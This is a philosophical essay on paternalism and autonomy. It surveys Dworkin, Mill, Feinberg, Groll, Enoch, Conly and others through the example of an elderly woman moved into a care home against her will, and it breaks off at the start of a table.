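# Paternalism and the harm done by acting on another person's behalf

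## What is paternalism, and how does it differ from helping someone who asked?

Paternalism is interfering with a person's choice without their consent, in the belief that doing so is better for them. States do this when they make motorcyclists wear helmets, and doctors do it when they keep a bad prognosis from a patient. Relatives often do it in smaller ways. The word is usually used as a criticism, though many people who dislike paternalism approve of compulsory seat belts. Philosophers and lawyers have argued since the nineteenth century about what counts as paternalism and when it is permissible.

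Suppose an older woman who lives alone has fallen twice. Her son and a social worker think she must move to a care home, but she refuses. If they move her anyway, they override her by replacing her decision with their own. If they accept her decision while still thinking it a mistake, they defer to her. The outcome affects both her autonomy, meaning her authority and ability to run her own life by her own values, and her welfare, meaning how well her life goes for her. An enforced move might leave her angry, frightened or humiliated because others took the decision from her, which is distress at being overridden. It might also do damage, meaning a lasting loss, such as the loss of her strength or her friends in the street, whether or not she notices it. Doctors call it iatrogenic harm when the help itself does the damage, for example if she stops climbing stairs, her legs weaken, and she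 falls in the corridor of the home.

### Three conditions and the cases that strain them

A common starting point is the definition in the philosopher Gerald Dworkin's *Paternalism* entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Someone acts paternalistically towards another person when their act or omission interferes with that person's liberty or autonomy, they do it without that person's consent, and they do it only because they believe it will improve that person's welfare or otherwise promote that person's interests, values or good. If the son and the social worker drive the woman to the home against her will, for the sake of her safety, all three conditions hold.

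Dworkin finds interference the hardest of these conditions to define. Force and threats plainly count. So do lies, so a son who tells his mother she is going "for a fortnight" has interfered with her choice without using force. A harder case is a wife who hides her sleeping pills so that her possibly suicidal husband cannot take them. She acts without his consent and for his good, but the pills are hers, and it is hard to name a liberty of his that she has limited. In Dworkin's other hard case, a father who distrusts one child with money leaves it to a sibling, with instructions to spend it in the first child's interest. The first child had no legal claim to the money. A son who declines to pay for a stairlift, hoping that his mother will then give up the house, is in much the same position as the father.

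The philosopher Nir Ben-Moshe, in *Internal and External Paternalism*, uses a wider condition, under which interfering with a person's decision-making is enough. This covers manipulation in general and probably the stairlift case, since the son is trying to steer his mother's decision. The sleeping pills case is still doubtful, because the wife doesn't interfere with her husband's deliberation and only removes a means of acting on what he decides.

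Consent raises a different difficulty, because a person who does not know what is going on neither consents nor refuses. Suppose the social worker quietly leaves home care off the list of options. She has acted without the woman's consent, so Dworkin's condition holds. Arneson (1998), in *Paternalism*, refers instead to restrictions that go against a person's will. On that wording the case is less clear, because the woman never had the chance to decide what she wanted. A person might also consent without the helper knowing. The woman might have privately agreed to the move on the day her son signed the papers behind her back. Read strictly, Dworkin's condition then fails and the son's act is not paternalistic. That seems wrong, because her view played no part in what he did. Ben-Moshe handles this case better by including acts done with indifference to a person's values, preferences or desires.

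Mixed motives make paternalism harder to define. The son worries about his mother, and he is also tired of the telephone ringing at three in the morning. Under Dworkin's "only because" condition, that second reason would mean he isn't acting paternalistically, and Dworkin himself asks whether the phrase is too strong. One way to repair it is to count the son's decision to move her as paternalistic if he wouldn't do it without his concern for her welfare, even though he also wants to sleep. If he would move her anyway, he is acting for himself. The philosopher Seana Shiffrin doubts that the definition should require a benevolent motive at all, and puts more weight on one person's substituting their judgement for another's. Dworkin recommends choosing the definition that is most useful for the problem at hand, and accepts that one made for doctors and patients may not suit a ban on unhealthy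 food.

His entry also distinguishes kinds of paternalism. Narrow paternalists are concerned only with legal coercion by the state, while broad paternalists are also concerned with interference by others, such as a hospital or a son. Paternalism is pure when it restricts only the people it protects, and impure when it also restricts others, as a law would if it forbade agencies to send carers to anyone who had fallen twice. Most paternalists aim at welfare in the ordinary sense, but moral paternalists are concerned with a person's character, and might stop someone from selling sex because they think it corrupts her. Moral paternalism differs from legal moralism, which would ban conduct simply for being wrong, whatever its effect on anyone's character. Nudges, which steer a choice without closing off any option, are borderline cases of paternalism because many of them interfere with nobody's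 liberty.

### Request, mandate, surrogacy, override

Most help is not paternalistic, and the difference often lies in the source of the helper's authority rather than in the act. If the woman asks her son to fit a rail on the stairs and he does, he is carrying out her request, even if he thinks the rail is a waste of money. But even a simple request needs interpreting. Kalle Grill points out in *Respect for what?* that a person may choose one thing while preferring another, and may have false beliefs that, if corrected, would lead her to prefer a third. Suppose the woman asks for the rail on the left because she has forgotten that the wall there is too weak to hold it. If her son fits it on the right, he is already using his discretion, which is sensible, though he could have asked her. The further he moves from what she said towards what she would say if she knew more, the more of the decision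 he makes himself.

Sometimes she hands her son a whole task, such as finding a cleaner or dealing with the bank. He will make choices within that mandate that she never sees, including some she would have made differently, and none of this wrongs her. Feinberg (1983), in *Autonomy, Sovereignty, and Privacy*, draws on the political distinction between sovereignty and delegated authority. A state that grants a region home rule can take that authority back, and its own authority is not reduced by the grant. Feinberg thought a person is sovereign over her own life as a state is over its territory, so the son has something like home rule over the bank account. He can abuse that authority even if she never tells him no, for example by ceasing to pay for the grocery deliveries that let her live at home. If she takes the job back and he carries on, he is overriding her, even though he began with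 her permission.

A surrogate decides for someone who cannot decide at the time. If the woman lies unconscious after a third fall, somebody has to choose, and there is no refusal to override. Under substituted judgement, the surrogate chooses what she would have chosen, so anything she said or wrote earlier matters a great deal. Manuela Sykes, an 89-year-old with dementia and a long career as a campaigner, was living in a residential home when her case came to court. In her lasting power of attorney, a document that appoints someone to decide for a person later, she had stated her wish to "remain in my own property for as long as this is feasible". Her solicitors, Irwin Mitchell, report in *Specialist Court of Protection Lawyers Represent Former Labour Councillor* that District Judge Eldergill referred to that wish and allowed a one-month trial of care at home. He framed the decision as one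 about her best interests, so it was not pure substituted judgement, but her own words helped to shape the result.

Surrogacy turns into overriding when helpers treat a person as unable to decide although she is able. The English case of KK came close to the example of the woman and her son. According to 39 Essex Chambers' *CC v KK & STCC* (2012), KK was an 82-year-old widow with Parkinson's disease, vascular dementia and paralysis down her left side. After official findings that she lacked capacity, she spent several months of 2010 in a nursing home and returned there in July 2011. The legal blog suesspiciousminds notes that it was by all accounts a good home and met her needs, but she wanted to live in her bungalow. The experts all said she could not make decisions about her residence and care. Mr Justice Baker disagreed after hearing her evidence, though he also held that the home had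 not deprived her of her liberty, as Mental Health Law Online's *Re KK; CC v KK* (2012) records. So, at least by the time of the hearing, KK was able to make the decisions that others were making for her in the belief that she could not. Spencer-Lane, in *Capacity and accommodation*, introduces the case under the heading of avoiding the "protective imperative", the pull that professionals feel towards whatever keeps a vulnerable person safe.

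The remaining case is overriding a competent refusal. The woman understands the risk and says no, and they move her anyway. This is the central case of paternalism, but the people doing it rarely need to call it that, because they can point out that she asked for help after her first fall, once told her son to sort things out, and has seemed a little confused lately.

### Soft and hard paternalism, means and ends

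The standard example for distinguishing soft from hard paternalism comes from John Stuart Mill. Someone starts across an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him. In *On Liberty*, Mill (1859) held that a bystander may seize the man and turn him back without really infringing his liberty, because liberty is doing what one wants and the man does not want to fall in the water. In Dworkin's version, a warning is useless because the man speaks only Japanese. A soft paternalist would hold him just long enough to find out whether he knows about the bridge. If he does know, and means to die, the soft paternalist must let him go on. A hard paternalist thinks it is at least sometimes permissible to keep holding him.

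Feinberg favored soft paternalism. Arneson (2005) reports in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* that, for Feinberg, protecting people from risks they voluntarily consent to is never a good reason for a criminal law.

Mill's next sentence greatly limits when the bystander may step in. When harm is possible but not certain, he wrote, only the person himself can judge whether his motive is worth the risk, and others should only warn him. He excepted children, the delirious, and people too excited or absorbed to reflect. Two falls make a third likely but not certain. On Mill's view, the son may tell his mother everything he knows about broken hips, but he must then stop unless she is in no state to take it in.

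The one voluntary choice that Mill would not honour was selling oneself into slavery. He thought no one should enforce such a contract, because in that single act the seller gives up all later use of the liberty that was the reason for respecting his choices. Mill thought this argument applied far more widely, although the necessities of life limit it everywhere. The argument fits awkwardly with a purely soft view, since it does not depend on doubt about whether the seller understood what he was doing.

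Paternalists also differ in the sort of mistake they think they are correcting. Weak paternalism, as Dworkin calls it, interferes only with the means people choose to reach their ends. A weak paternalist may make a driver wear a seat belt if the driver really prefers safety to convenience, or restrain a man who jumps from a window believing that he will float to the ground. Strong paternalism also interferes with ends. It would make a motorcyclist wear a helmet even if he prefers the wind in his hair, and restrain a man who jumps because he believes in being spontaneous. The woman's son would be correcting a factual belief if she wants above all to avoid another fall and wrongly believes that her stairs are safe. He would be correcting her values if she understands the danger and would rather risk the stairs than eat her meals in a dining room with strangers.

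This distinction is independent of the one between soft and hard paternalism. A driver who knows the accident figures and wants to stay alive, but never wears a seat belt, has arguably made an informed, voluntary choice of a bad means to his own end. Forcing him to wear one is both hard and weak paternalism.

### Two senses of autonomy

A helper has to know a person's ends to correct her means, and people's ends conflict and change. Ben-Moshe describes Mr R., a 42-year-old man who was paralysed from the neck down in a riding accident and will need a ventilator for the rest of his life. A few days after the accident, with full capacity to decide, he asks the doctors to disconnect it. Two years earlier, he had thought about this kind of accident and told his wife that she and the children mattered most to him, and that he would never prefer death to life, whatever his physical condition. An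 intern argues that the doctors should refuse the request because Mr R. is not himself.

A physician who gives blood to a Jehovah's Witness despite the patient's refusal, on the ground that society thinks such religious beliefs mistaken, judges the patient by an outside standard. Ben-Moshe calls this external paternalism. He calls the intern's case internal paternalism, because the intern judges Mr R. by Mr R.'s own standard, and he thinks this kind is easier to justify. He grants that nobody can be certain that a person's past judgements show who that person truly is. Another worry is that Mr R. now knows something about paralysis that he could only imagine two years ago.

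The intern's argument makes more sense if autonomy is divided into sovereignty and non-alienation, as Enoch (2020) does in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*. A person has sovereignty over a matter if she has the last word on it, and non-alienation if her own values or deep commitments determine how it goes. The two usually occur together, but when someone is weak-willed, a paternalist may bring her life closer to her commitments while taking the last word away from her. Suppose the woman has said all her life that she would never be a burden to her children, and her son now drives over four nights a week. Moving might suit her principles better than refusing to move. Moving her against her will would still go against her right to decide, and Enoch holds that paternalism always does so, at least on the face of it.

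A helper should rely on the second sense only to a limited extent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) separates basic autonomy, a minimal status that any plausible account must extend to most adults, from ideal autonomy, which very few people may ever reach. Basic autonomy is the barrier to paternalism. If a son could override his mother whenever her wishes were not perfectly her own, hardly anyone would have the final say over their own decisions.

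### What counts as "for her own good"

Suppose the move goes ahead. Three months later the woman sleeps through the night, has not fallen again, eats with two women whose company she enjoys, and says every Sunday that she wants to go home. She and her son might agree on all these facts and still disagree about whether she is better off, because the answer depends on what welfare is. The usual classification of theories of welfare is Derek Parfit's from 1984, which has three parts, although *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* argues for a more expansive one.

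Hedonists hold that welfare is the balance of pleasure over pain, which Jeremy Bentham measured by how intense the feelings are and how long they last. If the good nights and the lunches outweigh the Sundays, she is better off, and her own verdict matters only as evidence of how she feels. The standard objection is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give a person the illusion of any experiences she liked. Many people think it would be a mistake to plug in. Similarly, the son could improve her Sundays by telling her that the house is waiting for her when he has already sold it, and a hedonist has to count the lie as a gain for as long as she believes it. Roger Crisp, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry, warns against dismissing hedonism on this basis alone. Hedonists can reply that people get more pleasure by valuing real activities for their own sake,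 which would explain why plugging in seems like a mistake even if it isn't one.

On desire theories, a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. The woman wants to be at home, so on the simplest version the move has made her worse off. But that version also implies, implausibly, that an angry adolescent who puts a gun to his head to spite his mother would benefit from pulling the trigger, because that is what he most wants at that moment. Theorists therefore turned to desires about one's life as a whole. Cases like the orphan monk, who chooses to stay in the monastery with no idea what life outside is like, then led them to informed desires. When the woman first refused to move, she had never lived in a care home, so her son could fairly have compared her to the monk. After three months she has tried both and still wants to go home, which makes her case stronger.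 Crisp adds that, either way, only actual desires count on a desire theory, so the son does not benefit her by giving her what she would want if she knew more, unless she comes to want it.

Objective list theories hold that some things, such as friendship or knowledge, are good for a person whether or not she wants or enjoys them. On this view, the two women at lunch count in favour of the move. But autonomy may also be on the list, in which case she has lost one good and gained another, and there is no obvious way to weigh them against each other. Critics call such theories élitist because they let others judge a person's life good even if she dislikes it. Some philosophers respond with a hybrid theory, on which the items on the list benefit her only if she also enjoys or wants them. The lunches would then benefit her, but an exercise class she hates would not.

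Accepting any of these theories does not by itself give the son permission to act. Crisp observes that a theory of well-being has no direct moral implications. Someone can hold the most élitist view of what is good for people and still forbid all paternalistic interference with their lives, and on some readings Mill came close to doing so.

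## What is wrong with overriding someone if it makes them better off?

Many objections to paternalism are predictions that it will fail. Mill thought that people usually know their own interests best, and if he was right, a son who moves his mother against her wishes will usually make her life worse. But suppose the move does everything the son hoped for, and his mother is better off on whichever theory of welfare is correct. If he has still done something wrong, the wrong must lie in how he brought about the benefit or in a loss he overlooked.

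Most philosophers in this debate think overriding someone is still wrong in some way when it makes them better off. Kyle van Oosterum (2024), in *Paternalism and Exclusion*, describes the mainstream view as the claim that paternalism is wrong pro tanto, meaning that there is always a moral reason against it, which weightier reasons can sometimes defeat. A few stricter philosophers think nothing can defeat that reason. Defenders of paternalism reply that the reason is much weaker than it looks, or that it doesn't exist.

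### A life laid out in one's own way

In the third chapter of *On Liberty*, Mill wrote that a person's way of laying out his existence is best "because it is his own mode", not because it is best in itself. He argued that it is good for a person to live by a plan she made herself, and that anyone who overrides her makes part of her life follow somebody else's plan. So she loses something of value even if her health, comfort and company all improve. Dworkin, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, compares this with the view that plugging a person into Nozick's experience machine cannot improve her life.

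The problem with Mill's argument is that a gain in welfare can make up for a loss. If living in one's own way is one good among several, enough health and company will compensate for losing some of it, and we have supposed that the woman is better off overall. Mill's argument would still apply if living in one's own way mattered more than all other goods together, but that is hard to believe. A driver who survives a crash because the law forced him to wear a seat belt may go on to live forty years exactly as he likes. Even by Mill's standard, the law has made him better off. The argument gives the son a good reason to count something he would probably have left out, but no reason to hold back if the move is still better for her after he has counted it.

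Kantians raise a different objection, which does not depend on weighing benefits against harms. They hold that denying an adult the right to make her own decisions, however mistaken, treats her as a means to her own good and not as an end in herself. They often treat this as an absolute rule, and they already forbid lying and force, the main instruments of paternalism, even to protect other people. Dworkin points out that one can drop the ban on using these means to protect others and still keep the ban on paternalism. On such a view, a bystander may use force to stop a murder but never to stop a competent adult from harming herself. Anyone who holds this view needs to explain why the two cases should be so different.

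### Sovereignty

Feinberg argues in *Harm to Self* that the life a rash person endangers "belongs to him and to no one else". Because it is his, he has the final say over it, even if he decides badly, so long as other people's interests are not directly at stake.

1. A competent adult is sovereign over the part of her life that does not directly involve the interests of others.
2. Sovereign authority does not depend on how well the sovereign uses it.
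3. So the fact that she would be better off if others decided for her gives them no authority to do so.

The second premise is familiar from politics. A country does not acquire the right to annex its neighbour by being better at running railways. Feinberg similarly treats competence as a threshold. Phipps-Morgan (2012), in *Autonomy and Paternalism*, quotes his remark that a person just above the threshold "may rightfully rule himself" although he may do it badly. If the right to rule oneself depended on how competent one was, unusually clever people could rightfully take over the affairs of ordinary ones. *Feinberg's Anti-Paternalism and the Balancing Strategy* (2005) explains that, on his view, sovereignty above the threshold is all or nothing, so it may not be overridden even if the harm is large or a very small amount of coercion would prevent it.

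A person's sovereignty also covers their own future. Arneson illustrates this in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* with young people who take up smoking because it suits their self-image, knowing that older smokers usually regret it. If their choice is voluntary enough, Feinberg cannot support a ban for the sake of their future selves, because it would take the decision away from them now. On this view, even if the woman's son is quite sure that she will thank him by Christmas, her future gratitude does not permit him to override her today.

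Arneson replies that no right is plausibly absolute, because every right covers trivial cases as well as grave ones. The right to property covers even a spare shirt button, and the right not to be killed covers a man falling from a high building who is shot for target practice two seconds before he would hit the ground. A seat belt rule and a theocracy that dictates nearly every important choice both infringe the right against paternalism, but the seat belt rule takes away very little of anyone's control over his life. Arneson calls it "fanaticism" to insist on the right when the interference is slight and the good at stake for the person is enormous.

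He also doubts that Feinberg is consistent. Feinberg would let a government tax cigarettes partly to discourage smoking, so he accepts that harm to oneself is sometimes a reason for public policy. It would be odd for the same harm to stop being a reason when the legislature considers a ban. Feinberg answers that criminal punishment differs in kind from a tax because it carries condemnation and heavy penalties. That is a good reason to be slow to punish people, but it does not explain why the harm should count for nothing.

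Feinberg's test for voluntary choice raises a further difficulty, because under it the size of a harm helps decide whether others must respect a choice. He protects a choice only if it is voluntary enough, and he sets the standard higher when the harm is greater or harder to reverse. Feinberg can deny that he is weighing welfare against sovereignty, since harm no longer counts against a choice once it passes the test. But a grave enough harm can make the test very hard to pass.

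Arneson's case of a sulking young man, which van Oosterum adapts, is difficult for Feinberg's view. Tom feels cheated by the world because he has lost a job he wanted, or because someone else has adopted the rabbit he had hoped for. He is competent and not mentally ill, but he wants to end his life to express his disappointment, although he knows he will probably change his mind. Van Oosterum thinks it is plainly right to stop him. A follower of Feinberg must either leave Tom alone or conclude that his choice was not voluntary enough, and that conclusion seems to rest on what Tom is about to do.

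Cases like this have moved some of Feinberg's sympathisers. The philosopher Russ Shafer-Landau writes in *Liberalism and Paternalism* (2005) that Feinberg's argument once convinced him but that he is now less sure. *Comments on Richard Arneson's "Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism"* (2005) recalls that Arneson once defended a stricter antipaternalism than Feinberg's. It grants that Arneson's new view fits people's intuitions about imaginary cases, but objects that the view relies on an "ideal-regarding" idea of a person's interests, in which something can be in her interests because it fits an ideal of how people should live, whether or not she wants it. The commentary allows that this drawback may be worth accepting. It is a serious one for the woman, though, since her son and the social worker would be the people applying the ideal.

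Arneson's reply is more persuasive about seat belts than about care homes. It relies on cases where the benefit is enormous and the interference slight, but losing one's home and neighbourhood is not a slight interference. Someone could accept his whole case against absolute rights and still think that the woman's right should prevail.

### Whose judgement it is

Feinberg describes paternalism as a kind of trespass, but some paternalists do not trespass on anything. Daniel Groll (2018), in *Paternalism and Rights*, imagines Fatima, who is losing her hearing because she goes to loud concerts without earplugs. Her friend Rob hides her car keys so that she will miss tonight's band. He has interfered with her property, so it is easy to say what he did wrong. Now suppose she has no car and can get to the concert only by taking his, so he hides his own keys. He doesn't owe her the use of his car,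 yet he still seems to be managing her, much like the son who won't pay for a stairlift.

Shiffrin's account, from 2000, was made for such cases. Under her definition, which Groll quotes, a paternalist aims to affect another person or her sphere of legitimate agency by substituting his judgement or agency for hers. He does this in matters that concern her own interests or are legitimately under her control, and he does it because he regards his judgement or agency as in some respect better than hers. The objection that follows is that some decisions are hers to make, whether or not she makes them well. A person who replaces her judgement because he thinks his own is better treats her claim to decide as if it depended on her deciding well. He therefore fails to respect that claim, and he fails just as much if his judgement really is better.

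A defender of paternalism can accept that it substitutes one person's judgement for another's and still ask why the decision belonged to the person overridden. Shiffrin concedes that a full account needs a theory of autonomy rights to answer this. Groll illustrates the problem with ice hockey. When the Montreal Canadiens replaced Bob Gainey with Mats Naslund during a game, nobody lost anything that was properly his. Similarly, replacing someone's judgement sounds like a wrong only if the decision was theirs to make. Groll suspects that explanations based on interference with liberty or reduced autonomy have the same gap, and that they rely on an unstated idea of a right.

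To fill this gap, Groll proposes that competent adults have the right to be the only people who act solely, or overridingly, for their own good. Anyone else needs some authorisation to do so. This explains why Rob wrongs Fatima even when the keys are his. Groll argues that the right doesn't condemn surprise parties or gifts to charity, because people who do such things normally assume, with good reason, that their help is welcome. Couples give each other wide permission to look after one another, and students give their teachers narrower permission. A son may likewise put a night light on his mother's landing without asking, but he can't plausibly claim that this permission extends to moving her out after she has refused.

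Groll does not regard the right as absolute, so he can allow that a large enough benefit sometimes justifies infringing it. *On the Normative Connection Between Paternalism and Rights* (2022) disputes whether people have the right he describes. Groll says that a full defence would have to explain where the right comes from, and he mentions two possibilities. It might rest on adults' capacity to set their own ends, or it might protect some important interest of theirs. If it protects an interest, Arneson and others could ask why it should stand when infringing it would serve the person's interests better.

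### The insult, and the evidence for it

Jonathan Quong (2011) argues that paternalism is wrong because of how the paternalist judges the person he is helping. In one of his examples, which van Oosterum retells, a friend asks to borrow money. You refuse for his sake because you are sure he would spend it on something that would make him worse off, such as drugs. He has no right to your money, but to refuse for that reason, you have to judge that he can't be trusted to look after his own interests. Adults have equal standing as people able to run their own lives, and treating your friend as unfit to do so insults that standing, even if the refusal makes him better off.

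In 2016 Enoch raised a difficulty for every argument of this kind. Suppose your friend has spent each of your last four loans on drugs, and you believe, correctly and on good evidence, that he will do it again. People ought to believe what their evidence supports, so it is hard to see how you could wrong him by believing this. One might answer that a demeaning belief needs more evidence than an ordinary one, just as some philosophers think a belief needs more evidence when more is at stake in practice. Enoch considers replies like this and argues that none of them works. In any case, a higher standard of evidence would protect only people whose friends do not know them well. Groll, who once explained the wrong of paternalism in terms of disrespectful motives, is now more or less convinced by Enoch's criticism and a similar one by Peter de Marneffe.

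Overriding someone can still be insulting because of how it treats them compared with other people. *Paternalism at a Distance* distinguishes the judgement that one can do better for people from the attitude that one is better than they are. A person can have good evidence for the judgement without holding the attitude. *Paternalistic Discrimination* argues that it is disrespectful to deny only some people their moral power over their own good, even when the interference benefits them. Suppose the woman's other son is fifty and climbs mountains alone. His brother worries about him constantly but would never have him locked up to keep him safe. If the only difference is that she is old, she has a complaint that evidence about her stairs can't answer. But she would lose that complaint if the worried son were willing to override both of them, so it can't fully explain what is wrong with overriding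 her.

Enoch himself proposes that the belief is innocent and the wrong lies in acting on it. When your friend asks, "What's it to you what I do with this money?", he may agree with you about how he will spend it. He means that your reason for refusing is none of your business. Enoch draws on the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who wrote about reasons not to act on other reasons. In Raz's example, Ann, a banker, must decide on an investment at the end of an exhausting day. Her tiredness has no bearing on whether the investment is good, but it is a reason for her not to act on her own assessment, however sound it seems to her. Similarly, your friend's autonomy is a reason not to act on the fact that refusing would be good for him.

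### A will that settles the matter

Groll (2012) had reached a similar position in *Paternalism, Respect, and the Will* by considering medical care. Bob has had a stroke and needs a feeding tube to survive. He understands that the risks are minimal and the benefits large, but he refuses because he does not think the operation is worth the risk. If the doctor operates anyway, she may still have taken his refusal very seriously, weighed it with everything else, and decided that other considerations narrowly outweighed it.

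Now imagine a second doctor who weighs Bob's refusal in the same way but finds that it outweighs the other considerations, perhaps because a man who hates his feeding tube will get little good from it. She leaves him alone. She has done what Bob wants because he wants it, but on Groll's account she may still have failed to respect his will, because she treated it as one consideration among others about what would be good for him. Groll calls a will that prevails in this way substantially decisive. Bob expected his refusal to be structurally decisive, which means that it should have made the question of what was good for him irrelevant to what she did. On this argument, a competent person's will should be structurally decisive in decisions about her own good, and anyone who weighs it against other considerations gives it the wrong role. Overriding her is therefore disrespectful even if the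 weighing was accurate.

This explains some wrongs that don't go against anybody's will. In another of Groll's examples, Sabina secretly pays off her friend Ernest's debts. He would be furious if he knew, but the idea has never occurred to him, so she isn't defying any wish of his. In a variant, he has been longing to ask for her help, but she pays without considering whether he would want it, so she does what he wants only by luck. In both cases, Ernest's will played no part in deciding what happened to him.

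Groll's distinction is also useful when someone is not competent. Some clinicians at the ethics conferences he used to attend thought that an incompetent patient's present wishes did not matter, while others wanted to respect them as they would a competent patient's. Groll argues that such wishes do matter, but as considerations about what would be good for the patient. If the woman did lack the capacity to decide, her hatred of the care home would still be a reason not to send her there, and in some cases the strongest one.

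Van Oosterum has a serious objection to both Groll and Enoch, who want to say that paternalism is usually but not always wrong. A reason of Raz's kind takes absolute priority over the reasons it excludes. So if a person's will excludes considerations of her good, it excludes them however much good is at stake, and nobody may stop Tom. If her good can sometimes be great enough to defeat her will, then the two are being weighed against each other, and saying that her will settles the matter only means that it usually weighs more.

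Groll and Enoch could reply that a person's will excludes only some considerations of her good, and van Oosterum considers several ways of drawing the line. On an objective list theory of welfare, they would have to say which goods a person's refusal excludes, and there is no obvious principle for choosing them. On a hedonist theory, there might be a threshold of pain beyond which her refusal stops counting. But if death passes the threshold, it is unclear why years of excruciating pain should not, and if an outsider sets the threshold, she loses her say over how much pain to put up with. On a desire theory, her will might exclude considerations based on informed desires but not those based on uninformed ones, but Tom knows exactly what he is doing. Van Oosterum concludes that autonomy and welfare both supply ordinary reasons, which people should weigh against each other.

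The charge of arbitrariness is the weaker part of his argument. Most people think that a promise settles what they should do, and also that a bad enough emergency releases them from it. They could not say exactly how bad the emergency has to be, but few conclude that a promise is just one consideration to weigh among others. A competent refusal might work the same way. Groll and Enoch would still be conceding something, because a refusal would then settle the matter only within limits, and those limits would depend partly on the person's good.

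Jonathan Parry, another philosopher whom van Oosterum discusses, avoids the concession by making a stronger claim. He argues that a person can refuse to let others use her good to justify what they do to her, just as she can refuse to let them use her car. Once she has refused, the benefit to her no longer justifies anything. Van Oosterum replies that a reason can be about someone without belonging to her as a car does. He also considers whether Parry could say that stopping Tom would wrong him without being the wrong thing to do. Someone who breaks a promise to meet a friend in order to help a person hit by a car wrongs the friend but acts rightly. But stopping Tom would be right because it benefits him, and Parry has already ruled out that justification.

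### Respect as care for a person's ends

Defenders of paternalism argue that people who leave others to ruin themselves are wrong about what respect requires. Sarah Conly makes this argument most forcefully in *Against Autonomy* (2013). She imagines sitting next to someone who is about to drink antifreeze because he thinks it is a sports drink of the same colour. She tells him what it is, but he refuses to believe her. She would grab his arm, and she thinks any sane person would regard it as gratuitous cruelty to let him drink out of respect for his decision. In her view, ordinary life is full of situations that are essentially the same.

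1. Respecting a person includes caring whether she achieves her own ends.
2. People often defeat their own ends through errors in thinking, and information often does not correct them.
3. In those cases, the only way to protect their ends may be to prevent the choice.
4. So preventing the choice can be a way of respecting them, and standing back can be a failure of respect.

Conly's main example is smoking. When she wrote, about 20 per cent of American adults still smoked despite public education and high prices, and she thinks most of them probably wished they did not. She argues that telling them to live with their choices relies on the principle that those who fail deserve to fail, and that this principle is a poor foundation for equal respect. She also answers the charge that such laws are insulting. Everyone, including legislators, makes the kinds of errors she has in mind, so a law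 against cigarettes need not rank any group of citizens below another.

The man in the antifreeze case does not want to drink antifreeze, so a soft paternalist would grab his arm too, and the case does not support overriding a choice that someone has made knowing the risks. Conly replies that there is no clear line between knowing the risks and not knowing them. Many motorcyclists who ride without a helmet know that it raises their risk of grave injury, but they have never vividly imagined life after the injury. They "sort of know", and Conly thinks that most of us live most of our lives that way. She is right that knowledge comes in degrees, but some people clearly understand the risk they are taking, and the woman may well be one of them. She has fallen twice, and if she spent a night on the kitchen floor waiting for someone to come, she understands the risk better than her son does.

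A further objection is that one can serve a person's ends without respecting her. *Against Paternalism*, a libertarian reply to Conly, describes a helper who throws away the cigarettes of someone who wants to quit smoking, over the smoker's protests. It denies that this is respect, even though the helper is promoting the smoker's own goal. Sabina likewise promotes Ernest's goal of getting out of debt, and he still has reason to be angry. These cases suggest that respect includes at least caring about what a person is trying to achieve and accepting that she decides how to pursue it. Conly's argument supports the first well, but it does not show that the second stops applying whenever the two conflict.

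People also have more than one goal. A smoker may want to live to ninety and also to keep sharing a cigarette with his brother after dinner. Someone who bans cigarettes to serve his goals has to decide which matters more to him, and can get this wrong in a way that medical statistics won't reveal. Conly's argument is therefore strongest when someone has one dominant goal and is clearly mistaken about how to reach it.

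This gives Conly a strong reason for intervening in some cases, but it doesn't remove the reason against it. She could accept that result, since she claims only that autonomy is not valuable enough to offset what people lose by it. In her view, only costs and benefits, including psychological costs, decide whether an intervention is acceptable. She and Groll disagree about whether a competent person's refusal should be weighed against other considerations at all.

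Jason Hanna's *In Our Best Interest* (2018) defends a broader permission to intervene in a person's affairs whenever this serves her best interests and does not wrong anyone else. Hanna finds several common objections to paternalism unsatisfying, as *Why Libertarians Should Take Paternalism Seriously* reports. Under his principle, the person intervening need not show that she has made an error about her own ends. Bob is a hard case for the principle because the operation would keep him alive, yet most people think the doctor must not perform it. Someone who accepts the principle can answer that Bob's fear and loss of trust in doctors also affect his interests, so forced surgery would rarely serve them. But then whether the doctor may operate depends heavily on how upset Bob would be. If he is easy-going and would get over it within a week, the principle allows the surgery, whereas Groll's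 argument protects him as well as it protects any other patient.

### Three more good years

Suppose the move would let the woman live three years longer than she would at home. She would be in good health and would enjoy most of her days. She understands this and still refuses.

On Mill's argument about living in one's own way, the son has to weigh the years she would gain against what she would lose by living them, and the rest of her life, on someone else's timetable. If the added years are still worth having despite that loss, this argument gives him no reason to stop, though Mill's principle of liberty would still forbid him to force her. Feinberg would forbid it whether she gained three years or thirty. He would let the son investigate only whether her refusal is voluntary enough, and he would set that standard high because years of her life are at stake.

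For Shiffrin, the son's reasons matter more than the number of years. He wrongs his mother if he moves her because he trusts his own judgement about her life more than hers, but he does not wrong her in this way if he stops driving over four nights a week because he is exhausted, even if she then decides that she can't manage at home. Quong would say that moving her for her own good insults her. Enoch would let the son believe that she is making a terrible mistake, and tell her so as often as she will listen, but would ordinarily forbid him to act on that belief. In Groll's earlier account, a son who gives her refusal great weight but decides that three years outweigh it has misunderstood what a refusal is. Groll later allows that a large enough benefit could justify infringing her right, but does not specify how large it must be.

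The defenders of paternalism treat this case differently. Hanna's principle permits moving the woman if the move really is best for her and wrongs nobody else. Arneson's argument rules out saying that her right must win whatever the stakes, but it doesn't show that three years are enough to override that right when the interference would affect every hour of her day. For Conly, the answer depends on what the woman is trying to achieve. Her refusal defeats her own end if she wants above all to see her granddaughter grow up and refuses because she can't take in how dangerous the stairs are, but not if she wants to finish her life in her own house. Conly's proposals are also for laws made by an elected government. She expressly does not recommend that individuals interfere in each other's lives, so her view gives the son no general licence to move his mother.

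If he moves her anyway and the three years turn out as promised, Hanna's principle implies that he has nothing to apologise for. Those who think he infringed a right for the sake of something more important can say that he did the right thing but should still apologise, as one apologises to a friend for missing dinner because of an accident on the road.

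## Is being upset at an intervention the same as being damaged by it?

A person can be upset at being overridden without suffering lasting damage, and can suffer lasting damage without being upset. If a son moves his mother against her will, he will know within the hour how she feels, but he may need a year to find out what the move has done to her legs, her friendships and her ability to cook a meal. People who argue about paternalism often mistakenly treat her anger as proof that the move was bad for her, or her settling down as proof that it wasn't.

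| Distressed | Damaged | Example |
|---|---|---|
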